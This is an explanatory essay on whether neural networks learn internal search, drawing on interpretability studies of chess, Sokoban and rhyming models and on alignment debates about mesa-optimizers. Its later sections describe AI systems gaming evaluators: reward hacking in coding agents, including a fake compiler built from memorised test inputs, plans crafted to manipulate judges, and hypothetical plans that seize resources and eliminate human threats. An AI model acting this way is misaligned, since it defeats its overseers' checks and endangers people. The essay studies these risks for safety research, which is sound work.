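Psychologists have to infer what a chess player considered from speech, eye movements or the final choice. Researchers who study a neural network can record every number inside it, change some of them and run it again. Before researchers had done this with many networks that plan, people argued from theory about whether training would produce a search.

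### Whether training favours search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective, and if it contains an explicit representation of that objective. Gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the network it produces also runs a search of its own, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

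Whether a system is an optimizer under this definition depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but only its designer did any searching, among possible caps. Similarly, a network could in principle play excellent chess from a huge store of rules of thumb without being an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that training would often favour mesa-optimizers because search is compact. Suppose a network must get through one long maze with 100,000 left-or-right choices. Storing the whole route takes 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, while a programmer can write a general path-finding program in one or two kilobytes. If training favours short descriptions, the network may learn to solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

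They also argued that search helps a network cope with variety. Suppose that training has *P* bits of optimization to spend, and that the network will face *N* kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). Building in a search that supplies *x* bits in every situation uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

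(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 bits and building a search worth 10 bits uses 4,000 of them. With 100 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without the search and only 70 with it. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 10 bits without it and 16 with it. The search is worth building when the number of kinds, *N*, is greater than *f*(*x*)/*x*, which here is 400. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. One of its assumptions is that nothing learned for one kind of situation helps with another. When situations share constraints, one stored rule can work for many of them, which weakens the case for search.

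The same work gives reasons to expect that trained networks won't search. If training penalises slow models, it will tend to produce networks that use learned heuristics instead of searching. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov disputed the argument from compactness. A short program can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time, whereas a network's amount of computation is fixed from the start of training. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications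 in each. Any computation that such a network uses for search could have gone towards a better direct policy.

Vendrov also doubted that gradient descent tends to find networks with short descriptions, and thought that it tends to find networks with small weights instead. If trained networks had short descriptions, Vendrov argued, researchers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but by Vendrov's estimate in 2022 they could only halve it before its performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq answered that halving was a lot, and had some calculations suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that this equivalence would be a crux if it were true.

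Wentworth replied that training should favour general tools such as problem relaxation, because a few of them can replace many specialised heuristics. Search is also recursive, and a network that uses one retargetable search for every subproblem has to store it only once.

Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face situations unlike any they have met, where they can't have memorised a good response. If failure is fatal, this directly favours agents that can solve new problems. Wentworth agreed that the post should have included this point.

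Vendrov conceded the point about heuristics and thought the argument from recursion was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes information through each layer once for every token. *Searching for Search* explains that a transformer that needed the same subroutine several times in one pass would have to learn a separate copy for each use. Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness.

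That exception matters less now than it did in 2022. A model that writes out its reasoning runs all its layers again for every token and can use what it has already written. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it can apply the same subroutine in each of 1,000 passes.

In the comments, Vendrov also discussed AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a network with a tree search. Vendrov expected that the network did not search when used alone, but was unsure because AlphaZero's developers had trained it to imitate the results of searches. Researchers have since examined the internal workings of a very similar network.

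### Reading a plan and changing it

To look for a plan, researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a later move, from a network's *activations* (the numbers that its layers compute for a given input). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about its target, but the network may not be using that information. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the target. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe that seems to detect king safety from AlphaZero's activations but may really be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is strongly correlated with king safety.

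To find out whether a representation affects the network's choice, researchers have to change it. They can copy in activations from a slightly different input (*activation patching*), set activations to zero (*ablation*), or add a pattern that represents a different plan (*steering*).

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how language models write rhyming couplets, uses separate terms for evidence from probes and evidence from interventions. A place in the network holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better from activations there than from those elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations with those from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

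### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Given a position, it assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass.

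Researchers tested the chess network Leela on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning line, which begins with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding a piece, and then patched activations from it into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

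In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to cut the chance of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious role would cut it only to about 37%.

They also found a path by which this information reaches the decision. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions, which in Leela are squares of the board. In one head in layer 12, a single number controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to cut a 50% chance to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

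A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The patching and ablation matter more, because they show that Leela's choice of move depends on this information. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. They also chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions.

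In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. Cruz then tested 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two first moves about equally. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. At least two lines therefore affect the choice, which is a small amount of search even in Vendrov's sense.

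However, which of the network's attention heads mattered depended on whether the opponent captured on the square Leela had just moved to, and on whether the line ended in checkmate. A general-purpose search would have little need for such special cases. Cruz could not establish whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at what move the network would choose at each layer if the remaining layers did nothing. In one puzzle it favoured queen moves at the start, then captures, then checks by layer 9, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. There is no evidence that later layers evaluate the earlier favourites as candidates, although the sequence looks rather like babbling.

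In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found that the network was still looking ahead. It represented the later moves of the winning line, and they affected its output. Its last layers increasingly favoured safe play, while 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice.

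To test whether this preference was the cause, they steered the network in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The network had found the winning move but evaluated it wrongly, unlike the Swiss chess expert, who failed to generate the winning capture as a candidate.

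### How a Sokoban network builds its plans

To solve a level of Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, without an explicit model of what its actions would do. The network has three layers and runs each of them three times before every move.

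Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. For every square, the probes predict the direction in which the network will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Short chains of arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a chain starts along the obvious route, which turns out not to work, and a longer chain replaces it. When the researchers made the network stand still for its first five moves, its plans kept improving.

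To test causation, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so when random patterns were added instead.

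| Route and pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probes had therefore detected something that the network uses. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its plans. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Clearing the stored contents of these 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

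By examining the network's weights, they pieced together this procedure:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target as the beginnings of paths.
2. It extends each path a little at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and tends to go straight unless something is in the way.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through them.
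4. The negative numbers can also spread back along a path that has reached a dead end and erase its last steps, so that another path can take over.
5. When two paths would send the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

The network builds its plans piece by piece and prunes fragments of a path before a plan is complete. The last step comes closest to comparing whole plans. In one level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which the two routes weakened each other, both stayed active. But this comparison covers only two routes for one box, whereas babble and prune would mean generating and scoring a batch of solutions to the whole level.

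The network also seems to choose short routes without measuring their length. Paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter of two usually connects a box to its target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer route. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. After this change, the network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

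They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its channels act as a learned measure of how good each step is. The network is the best-documented candidate so far, but it does not fit Hubinger's definition perfectly. Targets raise the numbers in the channels and obstacles lower them, which is something like an explicit objective, but the preference for short routes exists only in how fast paths grow. The network is also retargetable only in a narrow sense, because every goal it can pursue consists of pushing boxes onto targets.

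Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that probes can mislead, because probes from earlier work had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Using such a probe to change the player's next move worked 20.7% of the time, while changing channels directly worked 53.2% of the time. For box pushes the difference was small, with 82.5% success using the probe and 86.3% using direct changes.

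Sokoban fits Vendrov's concession well, because the network is recurrent and Vendrov had expected search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes. But Leela's network looks ahead without being recurrent, and Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which also runs each layer only once. A network can therefore do some planning without recurrence, although the number of layers limits how many steps it can take.

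### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyme before writing the line that would end with it. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could instead have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers looked at the model's *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

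To test causation, the researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise in the rest, or their tools may have missed some plans.

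The model's two candidates in this example were last words rather than whole lines. The rhyme in a couplet is a taut constraint, like the shopper's calendar, so choosing the last word first rules out most possible lines before the model writes any.

Several groups looked for the same behaviour in open models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) proposed much simpler methods than Anthropic's and could change models' rhymes by steering them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered the rhyme features of models from the Qwen3 family and checked how soon the new line departed from the original. If a model composes a line to fit its last word, a new last word should change the earlier words too. Steering changed the earlier words more than random variation did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7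 billion.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Anthropic's experiment, steering worked at only one position, but that position was right next to the rhyming word instead of at the line break. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

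Jacopin's method could find only features that directly promote a rhyming word, so it might have missed a plan in some other form. In a further test without this weakness, Jacopin replaced everything a model had computed at the line break with what it had computed at the same point in a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four when nothing was replaced. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies rather than a refutation of it.

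In a control experiment in the same study, random features also had most of their effect at the position next to the rhyming word, although the effect was far weaker. An intervention that works in only one place may therefore show where the output is easiest to change, which is not necessarily where the model selects the word. Anthropic's result is more convincing because the line break comes several words before the rhyme.

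### Reasoning written out as text

Language models now do much of their planning in text before they answer. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four habits in this text: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They used Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time.

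Working backwards can greatly reduce babbling in such games. To make 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 9, a player can notice that 24 is 3 × 8 and then try to make 8 from the other three numbers (9 + 5 − 6). There are at most 108 lines of play with three numbers, compared with 3,888 with four.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, a Qwen model and a Llama model, with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen improved far more, and it already had habits such as checking its work and backtracking before the training began. Llama caught up when they trained it on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct ones, so the habits mattered more than the solutions.

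This is causal evidence about training, because adding the habits changed what the later training achieved. It does not show that a particular piece of backtracking helps produce the answer that follows it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly by replacing single sentences in a model's reasoning, letting the model continue many times, and comparing the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier step tended to have the most influence on the answer.

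In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write out the steps of an A* search before giving a route through a maze. The models often gave a correct route after writing invalid steps. Models trained on steps unrelated to the maze did about as well, and sometimes better. These models did not find the route through the search they appeared to write out. They were small and trained for one task, so the result may not extend to general-purpose models.

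A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one set of features had estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. The model gave this explanation after answering, so this example is weaker evidence about reasoning that comes before an answer.

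The number of attempts in a model's text is an uncertain measure of how much the model searched. It may have rejected other options inside the network before writing anything, and some of the attempts it wrote down may have had no effect on its answer.

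## Safety arguments that depend on how planners search

Several arguments about the risks of advanced AI make assumptions about how the AI would search for plans, and it isn't always obvious how much the arguments depend on those assumptions.

### Plans that fool the evaluator

In 2022 Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, asked readers to imagine an AI whose builders want it to make as many diamonds as possible. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the evaluator (Turner calls it a "grader"), predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The builders train the actor to find the plan that the evaluator rates highest. Turner's argument is roughly this:

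1. The actor aims at high ratings, which are not the same thing as diamonds.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and some of them would get a high rating only because the evaluator makes a mistake.
3. Nobody is likely to build an evaluator without exploitable mistakes anywhere in that space.
4. A capable enough actor will therefore find a plan that gets an enormous rating and makes few diamonds.

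If the evaluator is a simulated panel of wise people, for example, the winning plan might contain a message that manipulates them into giving it a huge score. A smarter evaluator may not help for long, because the actor can study how it works. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

Turner also compares two children. One values working hard at school. The other cares only about how highly their mother would rate their plans, and eventually notices that she overrates any plan that involves being near the gym teacher because she has a crush on him. The two behave alike at first, but the second child's behaviour gets worse as the child gets smarter.

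Turner considers an idealised agent that rates every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest rating. Choosing the highest of many ratings favours plans that the evaluator overrates, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*, and the effect is strongest when the agent rates every plan. Turner thinks realistic agents avoid the worst of this because they don't search over all plans, and reports considering at most three in most planning sessions. Someone who is grumpy while thinking about one of three research projects may pick the wrong project, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

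### What happens when selection gets harder

The optimizer's curse doesn't always make the choice worse. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve, and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve of the same width and are independent of quality. On average, half of the winning plan's lead in score over a typical plan is real and half is error. The winning plan will tend to be worse than its score suggests, but considering more plans still helps.

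Suppose that one plan in a thousand is a worthless trick that outscores every honest plan. The highest-scoring of ten random plans has only a 1% chance of being a trick, so considering ten is better than considering one. The chance rises to 63% with a thousand plans and to over 99% with 5,000, so a planner that considers 5,000 will almost always choose a worthless plan.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on where the evaluator's errors lie, so the number of candidates alone is not enough to predict it.

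Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed the rise and fall in a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They sampled up to 512 answers to each question, scored them with a *reward model* (a network trained to predict how good an answer is), and kept the one with the highest score. They also tried choosing the most typical answer. To measure how typical an answer was, they trained another network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the language model's ordinary answers. When that prediction is badly wrong, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge reliably.

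The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Questions | Highest reward: best | Highest reward: 512 | Most typical: best | Most typical: 512 | Both combined: best | Both combined: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
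| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On the reasoning questions, choosing by reward from 512 answers gave very poor results. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer did better on all three sets of questions. Most of the protection therefore came from staying close to what the generator usually produces. The reward model was weak, and a better one should allow more candidates before the results get worse.

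In *Certified by Abstention* (2026), the error rate among answers that a checker accepted rose as the number of candidates went from one to 32, so the effect doesn't always take hundreds of candidates. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that an answer is more likely to be a false positive if it passes only after many failed attempts. This is expected, because when correct answers are rare enough, even a checker with a low error rate will accept more wrong answers than correct ones.

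Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests of whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. For projects above 25,000 lines of code, the gap reached 100 percentage points in the worst case.

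Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the evaluator was supposed to measure. That is too broad, because an agent that honestly tried but got the connections between features wrong would also produce a gap. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, though, such as one agent's "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

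More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as the search continued. The type of search had no consistent effect. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points whether it explored a tree of versions, refined a single version, or refined one while keeping the best so far. Codex had its largest gap when it kept the best version so far, and OpenCode when it explored a tree. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps. These results support Turner's claim that systems exploit imperfect evaluators, but not a simple rule that searching through more plans makes the exploitation worse.

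### Why considering three plans may not be safe

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe. He argued that those plans are presumably not random, so it matters how the agent came up with them.

In the example with one trick in a thousand, a planner that draws three plans at random has only a 0.3% chance of drawing a trick. But a planner that works through subproblems could work out what the evaluator fails to check, build a plan around that gap, and find a trick on its first try, however rare tricks are. Planning through subproblems makes an agent less likely to stumble on a plan that fools its evaluator, but it also makes such a plan much easier to find deliberately.

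Experience with AlphaEvolve and similar systems supports Shah. A user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Random edits would almost never produce that loophole, but a language model that understands code can. According to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which gives advice on using such systems, reward hacking is more frequent and subtler when the generator can rewrite whole files than when it can make only limited edits.

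As Turner notes, the argument about motives doesn't depend on how many plans the agent considers. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't trying to fool their own sense of fun, but someone whose only goal was to find the plan they would rate as most fun would be. Turner's remedy is to build an AI that values diamonds themselves. Such an AI would not want to fool its own judgement, since that would lead to fewer diamonds. One commenter added that an agent able to think about its own planning would foresee that rating every possible plan leads to a bad choice, and would use another method.

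Shah doubted that this remedy avoids the problem. Suppose that during training the AI puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the builders reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The AI may then come to value pictures of diamonds, and pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued real ones. So the builders need a good evaluator during training to instil the right value. Turner answered that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a system that seeks the highest rating. This difference matters if the agent has several values that are mostly right, but it doesn't help if the main one is wrong.

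Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people search in the limited way Turner describes and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as one does. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but did not think this affected the main argument.

Shah also thought that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its mistakes. It could examine all the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan. Developers try to make evaluators harder to fool. For example, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which searches for proofs of olympiad problems, accepts a proof only if two language models approve it in all 16 of their judgments. Its developers chose this rule because wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, while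 wrongly rejecting one only delays it.

Judgments of the same proof are not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a judge fooled once by an answer tends to be fooled by it again, and that other judges tend to be fooled too. If judgments were independent and each had a 10% chance of approving a bad proof, all 16 would approve it once in 10¹⁶ times. But if 1% of bad proofs can fool every judge, adding judges will never bring the error rate below 1%, and an actor that aims for high ratings will look for those proofs.

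### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger makes an argument about plans themselves in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work across all the sciences.

Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. All they know about it is that it would achieve something far beyond current human ability, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, for three reasons:

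- A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that are powerful enough to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats.
- People's bodies, food and air are resources, and people are a possible threat because they could build a rival AI.

On this account, the danger comes from the task and doesn't depend on the AI being conscious or having some special kind of agency. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this obscures the main worry, agents that try to achieve goals.

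The thought experiment describes the plan space, but a planner with a blind generator and an evaluator that checks only whether a plan succeeds would produce the same kind of random draw. Nobody could run such a planner on a task this hard, because it would need far too many candidates.

Bensinger therefore needs another premise to reach conclusions about real AI, namely that machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation. Bensinger argues that people usually trust plans because the plans are weak or because human minds produced them, but that AI systems do not have human minds and their plans will not stay weak.

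Commenters on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* questioned both parts. One did not see why most successful plans would be lethal, given that short plans are more likely to be drawn. Suppose that each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of being drawn, and that describing how to seize resources takes 20 bits. Adding those steps makes a plan about a million times less likely to be drawn, so most successful plans will contain them only if they make success more than a million times as likely. That is possible if hardly any plan succeeds without them, but Bensinger doesn't show that this is the case. However, a short plan could be to build a program that works out the rest, and the outcome would then depend on what that program did.

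Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to applying Bensinger's argument to machine learning. He argued that any planner or training process can be described as a random draw from some distribution, so the description alone implies nothing about danger. Bensinger would have to say which distribution AI systems draw from and how it differs from the one people draw from. Pope added that human minds also came from a search process, and that their plans don't look like random draws. One commenter who shared Bensinger's worry suggested arguing instead that biology and culture shape human plans in ways that don't apply to neural networks. That version is better because researchers can study how much a network's plans differ from people's.

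Language models provide some evidence for Pope's view. Pretraining on human text largely determines their answers, so their plans start out much closer to human plans than randomly drawn plans would be. Bensinger anticipates this point, arguing that a system can imitate people well without working like a person, just as a weather model doesn't have to work like a cloud. Current evidence can't settle whether the resemblance would last in a system trained to do things that no person can do.

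A planner that works through constraints does not draw plans at random either, but it respects only the constraints it has. Someone planning a grocery trip doesn't consider stealing a neighbour's car, even though nothing in their calendar rules it out. People apply many such constraints without noticing them. Bensinger's argument still applies to an AI that lacks them, because checking plans only for success won't add them.

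### Giving a search a new goal

If a model does contain a search, researchers might be able to change what it searches for. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the name "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
2. Find its internal search process.
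3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, because researchers would set the model's goal directly instead of hoping that training had instilled it. They would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth expects that they would also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a half-formed search could do harm. He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. If the new goal were slightly wrong, researchers might not get a chance to correct it.

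The proposal assumes that the model has a suitable concept and runs a retargetable search. Shah doubted the second assumption. A model might choose the best of ten plans, or of a million, but most of the work would already have gone into generating them. Suppose one in four of its plans achieves the old goal, but only one in a million would achieve the new one. If someone replaces the evaluator but not the generator, the planner will need about a million candidates instead of about four.

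Wentworth thought Shah was picturing guess-and-check and suggested A* as an alternative. Shah answered that A* relies on heuristics, which might be just as specific to the old goal. Wentworth replied that a planner can produce new heuristics by relaxing the new problem, and that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. The proposal therefore suits a planner that works through subproblems and makes its own heuristics better than it suits a well-trained babbler. It also suits a completely blind generator better, since that has nothing to relearn, but such a generator is hopelessly slow.

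A planner of this kind runs many searches, each with its own goal. If a program is planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle through Sacramento, someone who wants it to go to Denver should change "Seattle" and let the program choose new stops. Wentworth therefore proposed retargeting only the outermost search. Shah agreed that a trained model could have this structure, but expected real models to be more specialised.

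Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for winning. Someone could retarget it to maximise its number of pawns, but its heuristics would be of little use and it would need new endgame tables. A retargeted AI might therefore be much weaker than one trained for the new goal from the start. Wentworth replied that most of the danger comes from general systems, not specialised ones like this.

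Shah didn't expect that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since employers give people new goals all the time. One colleague, for example, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates, and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. But an employee who takes on a new task still has their own reasons for working, so the example shows that people's subgoals are easy to change, not the top-level goal that the proposal needs to change.

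Hudson doubts that a learned search must contain a single consistent goal, because many procedures that count as search don't imply one. If most trained networks search without such a goal, finding the search might not reveal a model's goals or how to change them. Hudson suggests looking for smaller parts of a search, such as evaluating or modifying options, which would at least be evidence that a search is taking place.

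The Sokoban network partly supports this doubt. Its preference for short routes comes only from how fast paths grow, so it has no stored preference that someone could overwrite. But the network is small and specialised, and a more general system might keep its goals more separate from the rest of its planning.

Aiming the search at a concept could also fail because the concept is too imprecise. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a model may have concepts for the things people care about, but that these may be very fuzzy, since training makes them only as precise as the training task requires. A search aimed at a fuzzy concept will favour plans that fit the concept but aren't what anyone had in mind, which is Turner's problem again.

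Shah preferred methods that help even when researchers only partly understand a model. In *debate*, for instance, two AI systems argue before a judge, and one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens. Partial understanding is of little use for retargeting, which requires researchers to understand the search well enough to rewire it.

### Goals that leave room for other goals

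A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps with another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful, not because they love making it. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the two kinds of goal differ in a way that could make AI safer.

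In their example, a cook cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but it matters a great deal if the oven melts or the eggs break while the cook is getting the cocoa. The subproblem of getting cocoa therefore has an unstated constraint not to make the other subproblems harder.

In a restaurant, these constraints are much broader. A chef whose terminal goal is the restaurant's success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef has a reason not to waste any ingredient that might be useful. Other chefs are working on other dishes, so the chef should also put the eggs back where they expect to find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish, so this chef has a reason to leave them for the others, while a chef who cared only about one cake might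 take them all.

This resembles *corrigibility*, an AI's tendency to let people correct it and not get in their way. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the chef is considerate only towards colleagues with the same terminal goal, and might not mind ruining a taxi driver's day. They therefore suggest leaving out the terminal goal. An AI whose highest goals were all instrumental would try not to interfere with whatever is useful for a wide range of goals, including people's.

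The argument depends on planners dividing problems into subproblems. A planner that generates and scores whole plans has no subgoals for these constraints to apply to. If planners do work through subproblems, the argument's first step is sound, because a careless solution to one subproblem can interfere with another. For example, the courses of a meal, if chosen separately, might all need the oven at once.

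Planners often solve a subproblem by ignoring its effects on the rest, much as the FF planner ignores what each action makes false when it estimates the distance to the goal. A planner takes other subproblems into account when they limit what it can do, and a more capable planner has fewer such limits. For example, a chef who could cook every dish alone would have much less reason to put the eggs where other chefs can find them.

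Bensinger draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. If resources are useful for almost any goal, almost any ambitious plan will gather them. Whether the chef shares or hoards the plates depends on whether the other chefs are helping with the same goal, and the proposal removes the shared goal. Without a shared goal, the AI also can't decide between people who need the same resource. For example, if two restaurants want the last free building in a street, an AI that avoids getting in anyone's way can't help either of them get it.

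Training such an AI would also be difficult, because behaviour often doesn't reveal which kind of goal produced it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may be looking after their health. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training many copies of a system to work together on a shared task, as chefs do, and seeing what happens. Even if the copies learned to cooperate, they might have learned either to treat one another's subgoals as constraints or to value the shared task for its own sake. Their behaviour would look the same in both cases until their work affected someone outside the group.
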